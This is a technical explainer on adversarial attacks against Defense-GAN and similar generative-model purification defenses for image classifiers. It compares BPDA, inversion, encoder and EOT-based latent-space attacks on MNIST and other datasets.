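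Current classifiers are also far less robust than the limit allows. For SVHN, the theorem permits a classifier to require a change of up to 36% of an image's norm before a quarter of the images change label, while the tested classifiers required about 3%. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) also found a large gap between theory and the best classifiers, and concluded that such claims of inevitability don't apply to real image distributions.

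### Adversarial images made from scratch

An attacker who doesn't have to stay close to a particular image has even more freedom. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used a GAN that takes both a latent code and a class label. They searched for a code whose image people would assign to that class but the target classifier would not. Their objective favors images that the target classifier mislabels, keeps the code near a random starting point so that the results vary, and favors images that a second classifier, trained with the GAN, assigns to the intended class.

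Five people then labeled each image, and an attack counted as successful only if the majority chose the intended class. Attacks succeeded 86.6% and 88.8% of the time against two MNIST classifiers with mathematical guarantees for small changes. Against Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, they succeeded 85.2% of the time, while the best published attack with small changes had reached 10.4%. These results are consistent with the guarantees, which cover only small changes to existing images.

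Holes could account for some of the failures, since people rejected roughly one image in eight overall and about half for the digit 1. The classifiers' own errors better explain the successes, because people could read the digits. Song and colleagues also gave the images that had fooled Mądry and colleagues' network to five other classifiers, which classified between 77% and 95% of them correctly.

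Song and colleagues didn't test Defense-GAN, but a perfect projection onto their GAN's range would leave all the images it generated unchanged. Retraining the classifier helps more. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) found that standard adversarial training quickly stopped their attack, because the GAN stays fixed and the classifier can learn to label its images correctly. The same training failed against an attack that kept adapting the GAN to the classifier.

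## How did attackers get gradients past the projection?

Attackers replaced the derivative of Defense-GAN's search with something easier to calculate. Athalye and colleagues treated the projection as if it left the image unchanged, and cut accuracy on MNIST to 55%. Chen and colleagues later differentiated only a few steps near the end of the search, which let them defeat the defense with smaller changes to the images. Lin and colleagues replaced the search with a trained encoder, with less success.

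### BPDA step by step

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the real defense on the forward pass, so the attacker knows which image reaches the classifier, and replaces it with a simple differentiable function only to calculate gradients. Athalye and colleagues designed it for defenses with no usable derivative, but they say it can also give a better gradient when a defense is already differentiable, as Defense-GAN's search is in principle.

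If a defense returns an image similar to its input, the simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns exactly its input and so passes gradients through unchanged. An attack on Defense-GAN then repeats these steps:

1. Run the full search on the current image x′ to get the reconstruction G(z*).
2. Calculate g, the gradient of the attack loss ℓ at G(z*).
3. Change the pixels of x′ as if g were the gradient at x′, while also pulling x′ back towards the clean image x.
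4. Return to the first step with the new x′.

One update can be written as

x′ ← x′ − α [2(x′ − x) + c g]

where α is the step size and c sets the balance between a small change and a wrong label. As in Evaluation A, ℓ falls as the classifier's output moves towards a wrong label.

The gradient passes only through the classifier, so the search can't make it vanish or explode. But every update needs a complete search, which took 400,000 passes through the generator in Athalye and colleagues' experiments.

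The attacker has to keep the real defense in the forward pass. An attacker who used the identity in both directions would be attacking the undefended classifier, and projection removes most of the changes such an attack produces. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in both directions was completely ineffective against PixelDefend.

### Why the identity is good enough

Suppose that x′ lies exactly on the generator's range and that the search finds the closest point. The derivative of the reconstruction is then P, the orthogonal projection onto the range's tangent space, so the true gradient of the defended classifier's loss is Pg. BPDA uses g instead. Moving x′ by −αcg changes the true loss, to first order, by

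−αc · gᵀPg = −αc ‖Pg‖²

The two sides are equal because P is symmetric and applying it twice is the same as applying it once. A squared length is never negative, so a small enough step lowers the loss or, if g is perpendicular to the range, leaves it unchanged to first order.

The BPDA step consists of Pg, which moves the reconstruction just as the true gradient would, and g − Pg, which only pushes x′ away from the range. The second part doesn't affect the label but adds distance from the clean image, so the approximation makes the attacker's perturbation larger.

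The size of the difference depends on the number of entries k in the latent code and the number of pixels n. If g pointed in a random direction, Pg would be about √(k/n) times as long as g, or 40% as long for a 128-number code and a 784-pixel digit. This is only a rough guide, because a classifier's gradients aren't random.

The parabola G(z) = (z, z²) illustrates the step. The classifier from the previous section labels a point "positive" only if its first coordinate is above 0.15, so the clean image G(0.2) = (0.2, 0.04) is "positive". Because the label depends only on the first coordinate, g points along that coordinate, and a BPDA step of length 0.1 gives (0.1, 0.04). This image isn't on the parabola. Projection moves it to the closest point on the curve, at z = 0.106, which the classifier labels "negative", so the attack succeeds even though the step was computed without using the curve.

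Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, give a different explanation for why ordinary gradients fail. They expect the derivative of the reconstruction to be very small almost everywhere because many images share the same closest point on the range. But the derivative is small only for changes that point away from the range. With 784 pixels and a code of 128 numbers, changes in at least 656 independent directions have no first-order effect on an exact projection, while changes along the range carry over to the reconstruction in full.

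### When the substitution misleads

Real digits don't lie exactly on the range, so some error remains after projection, and the derivative of the reconstruction becomes J(JᵀJ + S)⁻¹Jᵀ, where S is the residual curvature. This matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues at a proper minimum, so the identity step still doesn't work against the attacker to first order. But if S nearly cancels JᵀJ in one direction, a tiny change to the image can move the reconstruction a long way, and the first-order calculation then holds only for extremely small steps.

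Even that guarantee disappears if the search stops before it reaches a minimum. The resulting matrix then depends on the generator's derivatives at every code the search visited, and it may have negative eigenvalues.

Jumps between valleys cause a different problem, because the gradient at the starting point can't predict them. In the earlier parabola example, lowering the first pixel of the input (0.2, 2) by 0.21 moves the closest point to the other side and changes the class, although based on the derivative, z should fall by only about 0.03. This jump helps the attacker, but on another image a jump could undo the progress of many steps.

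Random starts make the attack harder because the attacker calculates g at the reconstruction from one run of the search, and the next run may return a different image. An attack can handle this with Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several random runs. Recent work still combines EOT with BPDA. *PurSAMERE* (2026) introduces another defense that cleans images by iterative optimization. It tests that defense with the identity version of BPDA and averages over independent runs when the defense is random. To compensate for the approximate gradient, these attacks take many steps, for example 20 or 200.

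BPDA is also less effective against defenses that change images a lot. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that BPDA works relatively well against blurring and JPEG compression, which leave a clean image nearly unchanged. It is much less effective against diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then remove it in steps, introducing structured changes even on clean inputs. Defense-GAN is more like the diffusion models when its generator reproduces images poorly.

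### Evaluation B: 55% accuracy

After their on-range images failed against the real search, Athalye and colleagues attacked that search with BPDA and a penalty on the ℓ2 distance. This attack, their Evaluation B, reduced accuracy on MNIST to 55%. The largest ℓ2 distance among the successful attacks was about 4.0 over the whole image, or 0.0051 when divided by the number of pixels. Spread evenly, a distance of 4.0 would change each pixel by 0.14.

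Every successful attack stayed within 0.0051 per pixel, so robust accuracy at that budget is at most 55%. The 0.0051 can't be compared directly with the 1.45 for an undefended classifier, because 1.45 is a mean and Athalye and colleagues don't give the mean for Evaluation B. Jalal and colleagues describe 0.0051 as an average, but it is a maximum in the original text. Athalye and colleagues also once describe the same attack as having "50% success", but the 45% they give elsewhere matches the accuracy of 55%.

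In the slides for their 2018 conference talk, Athalye and colleagues listed Defense-GAN on MNIST as a challenge for other researchers and wrote that "we were able to break it only partially". The only other challenge listed was Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which Athalye's group had not been able to break at all. They found nothing that contradicted Mądry and colleagues' claims, whereas BPDA lowered Defense-GAN's accuracy by over 40 points from the 96% that Jalal and colleagues give as the claimed figure.

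Almost the same attack had worked much better on PixelDefend, reducing its CIFAR-10 accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%. PixelDefend can change each pixel only within a small limit, so its output stays close to its input and the identity function is a natural substitute for it. Defense-GAN doesn't limit how much its output can differ from its input. CIFAR-10 classifiers are also easier to fool than MNIST classifiers, which could explain part of the difference.

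The 55% is also an upper bound on robustness from a single type of attack. Athalye and colleagues don't mention averaging over the random starts in their description of Evaluation B, although they used such averaging (EOT) against other randomized defenses. Some images may have survived because of noise in the search, and a stronger attack might have fooled the defense on them too.

### The inversion attack

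Chen and colleagues argued that BPDA overestimates robustness because it assumes that the adversarial image lies near the generator's range. Their inversion attack estimates how the latent code responds to the image. It minimizes

‖x − x′‖² + λ · ReLU(h_y − h_y′)

where h_y is the defended classifier's score for the correct label and h_y′ its score for a wrong one. The second term reaches zero once the wrong label's score is at least as high. The constant λ plays the same role as c in the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the attacker finds it by binary search, lowering it after a success and raising it after a failure.

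Each update of x′ uses the shortcut described earlier. The attack first runs the search to find z*, then takes T′ = 5 steps of gradient ascent away from z* and five steps of descent back. It differentiates the classifier's scores only through the generator and those five descent steps.

Chen and colleagues compute a ratio for each candidate learning rate for this short path and choose the rate with the largest ratio. The numerator is the amount by which the ascent changed the reconstruction error. The denominator is the amount of that change that remains after the descent, plus 0.0001 to avoid dividing by zero.

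The attack also starts from two images, the clean image x and an image on the generator's range, and keeps whichever successful result is closer to x. The attacker finds the on-range image by optimizing the latent code, much as in Evaluation A, so the on-range images that failed against the real search are still useful as starting points.

### What the theorem guarantees

The exact derivative of z* is the earlier geometric series in A = I − ηH, with the short path's learning rate η′ in place of η. Chen and colleagues prove that their gradient approximates the terms of this series up to the power T′ if the search has found an optimal z*, η′ times the largest curvature is at most 1, and the ascent hasn't moved the code far from z*.

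The powers of A shrink slowly in directions where changing the code hardly changes the generated image, so the attack underestimates how far the code can move in them. To first order, this only shortens some components of the gradient. For an image on the range, the attack's gradient still lies along the range and, unlike BPDA's, has no component that projection removes.

The theorem doesn't require the climb. Five descent steps starting exactly at z* would not move the code, but their derivative would still contain terms from the same series. Chen and colleagues prefer a larger learning rate because the path then covers more of the error surface and so carries more information about x′. This conflicts somewhat with the third condition, that the new start should be close to z*.

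### An encoder to shorten the search

The inversion attack still has to find z* before every update. To save time, Chen and colleagues train an encoder to estimate a good starting code for the search. They draw two random codes z₁ and z₂, mix them as βz₁ + (1 − β)z₂ with a random β between 0 and 1, and generate an image from the result. Given this image, the encoder learns to output a code that generates an image as close to it as possible. The attacker trains the encoder once, before attacking any images.

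Chen and colleagues use the encoder only to choose where the search for z* starts. They warn that differentiating the encoder could give an inaccurate gradient and make the attack fail, because the encoder's estimate is usually further from z* than the result of the search.

### Distances and costs

Chen and colleagues measured how far each attack had to move MNIST digits to fool Defense-GAN, for generators with latent codes of different lengths:

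| Length of the code | Inversion attack, mean ℓ2 | BPDA, mean ℓ2 | BPDA / inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.76 | 11.60 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 5.64 | 9.24 | 1.6 |
| 32 | 5.57 | 7.13 | 1.3 |

The inversion attack needed almost the same distance at every code length, while BPDA needed twice as much with the shortest code. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the generator, which reconstructs images less accurately from a short code, so the assumption behind BPDA fails more badly. A shorter code would also waste more of each BPDA step, since a range with fewer dimensions leaves more directions in which a change has no effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that BPDA did well in Athalye and colleagues' experiments because the generator there was very powerful, with a code of 128 numbers.

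These distances look large because the pixels run from −1 to 1. On the usual scale from 0 to 1 they are half as large, about 2.8 instead of 5.57 for the inversion attack and about 3.6 instead of 7.13 for BPDA. Both lie between the mean of 2.1 in Evaluation A and the maximum of 4.0 in Evaluation B, though the generators, image sizes and tasks differ.

Chen and colleagues also compared their attack with NES, short for natural evolution strategies, which needs no derivatives. NES adds small random changes εᵢ to the image, runs the complete defense on each altered copy, and estimates the gradient of a classifier score F as

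(1 / nσ²) · Σ εᵢ F(x′ + εᵢ)

where n is the number of copies and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Changes that raise the score count positively, so the average tends to point uphill. Because NES measures what the real defense returns, it makes no assumption about the range and can register a jump between valleys. However, each copy needs its own search.

With 75 updates per attack, as in their experiments, the published costs per update imply these totals for one value of λ:

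| | Inversion attack | BPDA | NES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches per update | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Steps per search | 150 | 300 | 300 |
| Search steps in 75 updates | 11,250 | 22,500 | 1,125,000 |

Even 50 copies give a poor estimate of the gradient. For a 32 × 32-pixel digit and a perfectly linear score, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients would be about 0.22 at best, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the classifier was more accurate under NES and BPDA than under the inversion attack at equal distances.

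The comparison with BPDA has some weaknesses. The inversion attack needs half the computation because of its encoder, which could also shorten the searches in a BPDA attack. Chen and colleagues gave all three attacks 75 updates, but Athalye and colleagues had noted that BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary gradient attack. Chen and colleagues also don't mention giving BPDA the second starting image, the one on the generator's range. Some of BPDA's extra distance could come from these test conditions, although they don't obviously explain why the gap grew as the code became shorter.

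Chen and colleagues also ran small experiments, using only two classes at a time and plotting accuracy for 100 images. The distances may be larger than on the full MNIST task, because an attacker has to turn a 3 into a 5 rather than into any of nine wrong digits. The main text describes a single search per update and no random restarts, so it's unclear how the attack would perform against the original defense's ten restarts.

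Chen and colleagues' inversion attack took less computation than BPDA and made smaller changes to images, but they still judged Defense-GAN's protection in their tests comparable to that of adversarial training. The inversion attack also beat BPDA against Analysis by Synthesis. With codes of 32 numbers, it needed a distance of 3.90, while a version of BPDA adapted to that defense needed 5.34.

### Replacing the search with an encoder

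Lin and colleagues took the gradient from an encoder, I, an approach Chen and colleagues later advised against. G(I(x)) is an ordinary network that approximates the projection, so the attacker can differentiate the classifier's output on G(I(x)) with respect to the pixels of x. The attacker then tests the resulting image on the real defense. Lin and colleagues call this a reparameterization attack, but it changes pixels, whereas Evaluation A changes the latent code.

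In theory this gradient can be as good as BPDA's. Let K be the encoder's matrix of derivatives. If the encoder recovers the code of every generated image exactly, then KJ is the identity matrix, and for an image on the range

P(JK)ᵀg = Pg

The encoder's gradient, (JK)ᵀg, therefore has the correct component along the range. It may also have a component pointing away from the range, whose size depends on how the encoder responds to images the generator can't produce. Lin and colleagues trained their encoder only on generated images, so its training didn't constrain that response.

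They obtained these accuracies for Defense-GAN:

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 81% | 44% | 89% |
| FGSM on the classifier alone | 83% | 34% | 43% | 88% |
| Carlini-Wagner on the classifier alone | 96% | 80% | 44% | 88% |
| Encoder stand-in | 92% | 54% | 44% | 89% |
| BPDA | 79% | 59% | not reported | not reported |

The encoder attack did more damage than BPDA on Fashion-MNIST but less on MNIST, and it had no visible effect on CIFAR-10 or CelebA. FGSM, which didn't account for the defense, did more damage than the encoder attack on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. This resembles the warning signs in the original white-box results, but the attacks may have had different perturbation limits. FGSM could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on these two datasets, and Lin and colleagues don't state a limit for the encoder attack or BPDA.

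The images that the encoder attack produced often failed to fool even an undefended classifier, which correctly labeled 96% of them on CelebA (97% for clean images) and 84% on CIFAR-10 (95% for clean images). The attack probably failed to find damaging changes on those datasets, so Defense-GAN's unchanged accuracy is not evidence that it is robust. On CIFAR-10, the encoder also imitated the search poorly, and its reconstructions had more than three times the mean squared error of those from gradient descent.

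BPDA fooled the defenses on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, but it needed such intense noise that Lin and colleagues left out the accuracies. They took this as a sign that small changes can't easily fool their own method, which starts Defense-GAN's search from the encoder's code. Another explanation is that the identity is a bad substitute for the projection on photographs, where reconstructions differ a lot from the originals. In that case, most of the noise BPDA added would not help fool the classifier, and an attack with better gradients might need much less.

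On MNIST, attacks on the classifier alone mostly altered the background around a digit, but BPDA attacks on the complete defense had to erase parts of the strokes. Changes to the strokes are more likely to survive projection because the generator can produce a digit with a missing stroke more easily than one surrounded by faint noise.

A detector could also identify the attacks by comparing an image with its reconstruction. Lin and colleagues measured the distance between the classifier's features for the two. With Defense-GAN on MNIST, this distance separated clean images from BPDA images with an AUC of 0.87, and from encoder-attack images with an AUC of 0.98. To avoid detection, an attacker would also have to make the image resemble its reconstruction, which neither attack tried to do.

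### From approximate to exact gradients

Attacks on later defenses increasingly avoid these substitutes. *FlowPure* (2025), which introduces a purification method for photographs, calls BPDA a weaker adaptive attack because its gradients are approximate. Under a stronger attack that used exact gradients of a surrogate for the purification process, accuracy fell to 43% on CIFAR-10 and below 17% on CIFAR-100.

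An attack can also differentiate through every step without storing all of them. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) does this for randomized, iterative purification by saving checkpoints and recomputing what the backward pass needs. Its memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. It combines the exact gradients with PGD and EOT.

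This removes one of the practical obstacles that Samangouei and colleagues had relied on, but it doesn't help if the derivative of an unfinished search explodes. A rough gradient may therefore still be more useful than an exact one for a search like Defense-GAN's.

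## How was accuracy cut to 3%, and how large were the changes?

In a 2018 conference talk, Athalye and colleagues challenged other researchers to break Defense-GAN completely. Jalal and colleagues did so in the 2019 version of their paper, cutting its accuracy on the test digits to 3%. Like Evaluation A, their attack searched the generator's range for a misclassified image near each real digit, but it looked for one that would stay misclassified even if the projection slightly missed it. The attack could change each digit by an ℓ2 distance of up to 4.0, almost three times the average change that fools an undefended classifier.

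### Invert and Classify

Jalal and colleagues began by proposing a defense, Invert and Classify, in the first version of their paper, from December 2017. Athalye and colleagues describe it as nearly identical to Defense-GAN. The method rejects an image x without labeling it if its distance from the reconstruction, ‖G(z*) − x‖, is η or more. In this section, η is the rejection threshold, not the learning rate of earlier formulas. The method's pseudocode uses a single random start, whereas Defense-GAN restarts its search several times.

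The 2017 version reported that the inexact search protected the defense from adversarial images inside the generator's range. Jalal and colleagues did not consider this a strength, writing that they "would not hope to base its security on the noise". Their 2019 attack on Defense-GAN removed that protection.

### The overpowered attack

Suppose an attacker changes an image x to x′ and keeps the ℓ2 distance between them within ε. Invert and Classify replaces x with some generated image G(z) and x′ with another, G(z′). If it accepts both, each reconstruction is within η of its input, and the triangle inequality gives

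‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ ‖G(z) − x‖ + ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + ε

Every successful attack on an accepted image therefore implies a pair of generated images that are at most 2η + ε apart and have different labels. Jalal and colleagues search for such pairs directly:

maximize over z and z′: the difference between C(G(z)) and C(G(z′))

subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + ε

where C is the classifier's output. They call this the overpowered attack because it gives the attacker more freedom than a real one has. The attacker chooses both images, neither has to resemble a particular real image, and nothing requires the defense's search to return them.

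If no such pair exists, no change within the budget can move an accepted image to a different accepted label. This holds even if the defense's search is poor, because η limits the distance from the input to whatever image the search returns. But a gradient search for pairs that finds none doesn't prove that none exists, and an existing pair may be useless against the real defense.

The bound is also loose when the generator is poor, because it includes η twice. Bora and colleagues measured an error on clean MNIST digits that corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 2, so with their generator, η would have to be above 2 to accept a typical digit. If the attacker's budget were 1.5, the two generated images could then be 5.5 apart, which is far enough that they could easily show different digits.

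### Pairs of faces

Jalal and colleagues tried the overpowered attack on a classifier that sorted CelebA faces by gender. They set the limit 2η + ε to about 1.57, which corresponds to a mean squared difference of 0.0002 per color value in a 64 × 64 image. After 10,000 steps, they accepted a pair if its mean squared difference was below 0.0005. If color values range from −1 to 1, as in the first version of the paper, a typical value in an accepted pair differs by at most about 1% of the full range.

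The classifier gave different labels to 57% of the accepted pairs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, averaged 2.47 between the two outputs. A drop in one class's probability from 95% to 6% would produce a divergence of about that size.

Some of these label changes aren't clear mistakes. The faces often combined features of both classes, and the two images in a pair differed in small but relevant details, such as facial hair or eye width. Jalal and colleagues report that people often couldn't tell the class either. They mainly object that the classifier was almost certain of its answer even for ambiguous faces and reversed it after a tiny change.

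None of these pairs fooled the complete defense, but the paper lists 0% accuracy for Invert and Classify under the overpowered attack, compared with 84% on clean faces. The 0% is presumably based on the assumption that the projection returns each generated image unchanged, like the 0% that Athalye and colleagues give for the principle behind Defense-GAN.

### Making the attack survive the search

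For an attack on a given digit x, the attacker can no longer choose both images freely. Jalal and colleagues keep x fixed and search for one latent code:

maximize over z: the average of ℒ(G(z) + σu) over random directions u

subject to ‖G(z) − x‖ / 784 ≤ 0.0051

Here u is a unit vector in a random direction, so σ is the exact ℓ2 length of the added noise. The loss ℒ is the classifier's highest score for any wrong label minus its score for the correct one, so it is positive when the classifier is wrong.

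This is a form of Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Andrew Ilyas, who worked on this attack, had helped Anish Athalye develop EOT in 2017. Normally an attacker would average over random runs of the defense. With 100 runs of the long search that Athalye and colleagues used, each attack step would take 40 million passes through the generator. With noise added to G(z) instead, each step takes one pass through the generator and 100 through the classifier.

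The noise only roughly approximates the search's errors. The search always returns an image in the generator's range, whereas most random noise moves the image out of that range. But the attacker doesn't know which image the search will return. If the classifier is wrong in most directions around G(z), it is probably also wrong about that image.

Even without the noise, this objective would push the image deeper into the wrong region than Evaluation A does, because the attacker maximizes the loss within a fixed budget and so has every reason to use all of it.

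The parabola G(z) = (z, z²) illustrates this. The clean image is again G(0.2), and the classifier wrongly labels an image "negative" when its first coordinate is below 0.15. With a budget of 0.2, the attacker can move as far as z = 0.004. A search that starts at 0.5 and takes 20 steps with a learning rate of 0.05 ends at 0.051. That is 0.047 away from the attacker's point but still below 0.15, so the label is still wrong. The same search had produced the correct label for the image at z = 0.14.

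The noise matters when the misclassified region is small. Suppose one candidate image has a loss of 5 but lies in a misclassified region of radius 0.3, outside which the loss is −3. Another has a loss of 1 everywhere within a distance of 1 from it. An attack without noise selects the first. With σ = 0.5, every noisy copy of the first image falls outside the region, so its average loss is −3 and the attack selects the second. An inexact search could easily leave the region in the same way.

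If the classifier's scores were linear around G(z), the effects of noise in opposite directions would cancel and the average would barely change. The noise therefore has to be large enough to reach points where the scores are not linear. In 784 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular one, so noise of length 3.5 typically moves an image only 3.5/28, or 0.125, along the direction to which the classifier is most sensitive. This may be why some attacks needed noise almost as large as the perturbation budget.

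### The algorithm

Jalal and colleagues enforce the budget with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a number that sets the penalty for exceeding it. The attack on a digit x has these steps:

1. Find the reconstruction of x, the generated image G(z*) closest to it.
2. Set z to z* and λ to 1,000.
3. Draw 100 noise vectors of length σ, add each to G(z), and add up the 100 losses.
4. Add λ · (0.0051 − ‖G(z) − x‖ / 784) to this sum.
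5. Change z to increase the total, and change λ to decrease it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a fixed number of times.
7. Start again from step 2 for each restart, and keep the result with the largest average loss.

The expression in step 4 is negative when the image is over the budget. Increasing λ then lowers the total, so step 5 raises the penalty until the attack moves the image back towards x. When the image is inside the budget, the penalty falls and the attack can move further away. The learning rate for λ is 10,000, so λ rises by 10 at each step when an image exceeds the budget by 0.001 per pixel, an ℓ2 distance of about 0.8.

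All restarts begin at the same code z* and differ only in the noise drawn for each, whereas the restarts in Defense-GAN's own search begin at different codes. Unlike BPDA, the attack doesn't need to run the defense's search for every update.

### Results against the long and the short search

Jalal and colleagues then gave their images to the complete defense, with both of the search settings in use:

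| Defense's search | Generator passes per image | Noise length σ | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 steps, 20 restarts (Athalye and colleagues) | 400,000 | 0.5 | 3% |
| 200 steps, 10 restarts (Samangouei and colleagues) | 2,000 | 1 to 3.5, chosen for each image | 5% |

The 3% accuracy is for all 10,000 MNIST test images, so the defense misclassified about 9,700 of them after the attack. Classifying the attacked images took about four billion passes through the generator, far more than most researchers would run to test a defense for handwritten digits.

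The longer search was slightly easier to fool, and a small amount of noise was enough. Extra steps bring the reconstruction closer to the image the attacker submitted, which helps the attacker here because that image is itself a generated one. Against the less consistent 200-step search, Jalal and colleagues tried six noise lengths from 1 to 3.5. That inconsistency made the attack more laborious, but accuracy was only two percentage points higher.

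The 5% also depends on how one counts successes. Morlock and Wang (2020), in *MAD-VAE*, reused the attack code to test defenses based on variational autoencoders. They report that Jalal and colleagues counted a digit as correctly classified only if the classifier was right at every noise setting. Morlock and Wang applied this rule to their own results and also calculated ordinary accuracy over all the attacked images. Defense-VAE, which cleans an image in a single pass through an autoencoder, scored 33.5% under the strict rule and 44.4% under the ordinary one. The gap was 10 to 11 percentage points for all five models they tested.

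With six attempts per digit, the gap could be larger for Defense-GAN. If each attempt succeeded independently with a probability of 39%, every attempt would fail on only 5% of digits. The attempts on one digit are surely related, so the true success rate per attempt is probably higher, but it can't be determined from the published figure.

An attacker with full knowledge of the defense can run a private copy and submit whichever image works best. That is a fair use of white-box access, and robust accuracy should reflect the best attack on each image. However, the defender's search starts from new random codes each time, so an image that fooled one run may not fool the next. Athalye and colleagues tested two other randomized defenses more strictly, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy still fell to 0% for one and below 10% for the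 other. The 5% for Defense-GAN doesn't show how many images would fool the classifier in all ten runs.

The 3% and 5% are both results on MNIST digits. That success doesn't necessarily carry over to faces, where the pairs from the overpowered attack had failed against the full defense.

### How large is 0.0051?

The limit of 0.0051 per pixel, or about 4.0 over the whole digit, comes from Athalye and colleagues' BPDA attack, where it was the largest distance among the successful changes. Jalal and colleagues call this figure an average but apply it as a maximum for every image, so their attack stays within the limit whether it is treated as an average or a maximum.

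The two attacks may still differ in their typical distances. BPDA penalized distance, so many of its successful images may have had distances well below 4.0. The latent attack does not favor smaller distances once an image is within the limit, so most of its images probably have distances near the limit.

These are the distances that bear on the comparison, for pixels from 0 to 1. The squared distance in the second column is also the number of pixels the attacker could turn from black to white while leaving the rest unchanged:

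| ℓ2 distance | Squared distance | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1.45 | 2.1 | Mean change that fooled an undefended classifier (Athalye and colleagues) |
| 1.5 | 2.3 | Smaller budget in tests of adversarially trained classifiers (Jalal and colleagues) |
| 2.1 | 4.5 | Mean change in Evaluation A, for a perfect projection (Athalye and colleagues) |
| 2.5 | 6.3 | Larger budget in tests of adversarially trained classifiers (Jalal and colleagues) |
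| 2.8 | 7.8 | Mean change in the inversion attack, for the digits 3 and 5 only (Chen and colleagues) |
| 4.0 | 16.0 | Limit for the 3% and 5% results (Jalal and colleagues) |

A distance of 4.0 is 2.8 times the mean for an undefended classifier, and more than seven times as large when both are squared. The mean is equivalent to turning about two black pixels white, which would add only a speck. A distance of 4.0 is equivalent to turning sixteen white, enough for a stroke two pixels wide and eight long, which could close the top of a 4 and make it look like a 9.

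However, Samangouei and colleagues had claimed robustness to larger changes than this. Their FGSM attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3, which allowed an ℓ2 distance of up to 8.4. The comparison isn't exact, because an image within an ℓ2 distance of 4.0 can contain single pixels that changed by much more than 0.3. But their Carlini-Wagner tests had no distance limit, so a successful attack at any distance contradicts the near-perfect accuracy they reported there.

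### When the digit itself changes

Random or pixel-level noise with a length of 4.0 leaves most digits readable. An attack in latent space changes the image through the generator, which produces strokes, so a change of the same size can consist entirely of lengthening, erasing or bending a line.

Morlock and Wang object to the attack for this reason. They show a digit that the attack changed by an ℓ2 distance of 3.82, within the limit of 4.0, and that looked to them like a different digit. They say there were many more such examples. If the image now shows another digit, the classifier is right to change its answer, and counting this as a failure underestimates the defense. They suggest a tighter ℓ2 limit or a different measure of distance, and leave the problem open.

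Their examples come from attacks on autoencoder defenses, so they don't show how often the problem occurred in the attack on Defense-GAN. That attack has the same weakness, because its objective depends on the distance from x and the classifier's output but not on whether a person would still read the original digit. In the 2017 version of their paper, Jalal and colleagues had proposed calling two images an adversarial example only if a "reasonable person" would put both in the same class. Some of the 97% may not meet that definition. Song and colleagues had addressed this problem in their own attacks by asking five people to label each image.

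The objection probably doesn't explain most of Defense-GAN's drop in accuracy. Evaluation A found misclassified images in the range at a mean distance of only 2.1, so for many digits the attack could cross the classifier's boundary with about half the budget. It could use the rest to move further past the boundary, making errors in the search less likely to undo the misclassification. But moving further may also make the image look more like the wrong digit.

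### Accuracy at smaller budgets

At a distance of 4.0, the attack cut accuracy to 3%, compared with 55% under BPDA. The difference came from a better attack, since the distance limit and the settings of the defense's search were the same. Errors in the projection had stopped images that were only just misclassified, but they rarely stopped images chosen to tolerate those errors.

The result is much weaker evidence about whether Defense-GAN is better than no defense. An undefended classifier that fails at a mean distance of 1.45 would probably also have an accuracy near zero at 4.0. Any advantage would have to appear at smaller distances, which the 3% figure does not measure. Evaluation A suggests there is some advantage, because even with a perfect projection the attacker needed a mean distance of 2.1 instead of 1.45. The inversion attack of Chen and colleagues also needed more than 1.45,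 though they tested a different generator on only two digits.

The 3% is also not evidence that adversarial training works better. Jalal and colleagues tested their adversarially trained classifiers only at distances of 1.5 and 2.5. Between those distances, accuracy fell from 89.9% to 75.9% for a classifier trained by Mądry and colleagues' method, and from 91.8% to 68.9% for one trained with TRADES, a variant that balances clean accuracy against robustness. Those drops came from increasing the attacker's allowed distance by 1.0, and a distance of 4.0 would add another 1.5.

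The missing measurement is a curve of Defense-GAN's accuracy against distance, for all ten digits and with the original search settings. Jalal and colleagues published their code and trained networks, and their algorithm sets the budget with a single number, 0.0051. Changing it to 0.0019 would test the defense at about the distance that fools an undefended classifier. The attacker might then have to choose σ again, because a smaller budget leaves less room for errors in the search.

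## Could the projection be repaired?

Between 2018 and 2023, researchers tried to improve on Defense-GAN in four ways. They scored how realistic each reconstruction looks, started the search from a better latent code, trained the classifier on pairs of generated images, and estimated the attack together with the clean image. Three of the four methods kept the projection, and only Lin and colleagues attacked theirs with gradients that accounted for it. None of the three was tested against the latent-space attack that cut Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%. Most newer purifiers use diffusion models instead of GANs, and their measured robustness still depends heavily on which attack is used.

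### Adding the discriminator's score

Defense-GAN discards the discriminator D after training. Santhanam and Grnarova kept it in their method, Cowboy, which searches for the latent code that minimizes

(1 / 2σ²) · ‖G(z) − x‖² − log D(G(z))

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is small when the discriminator rates the generated image as real. The formula comes from treating closeness to x and realism as independent and maximizing the product of their probabilities. The constant σ sets the balance between the two terms. With σ = 1, doubling the discriminator's score offsets an extra 1.4 in squared error, because log 2 is about 0.69.

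The new term could help the search avoid holes in the latent space, because a good discriminator should give the unrealistic images there a low score. But the term offers little protection against ordinary classification errors, because a readable digit that the classifier mislabels still looks real. The discriminator can also be wrong, as in a small test with two clusters of points, where it gave high scores to regions that had contained no real or generated examples during training.

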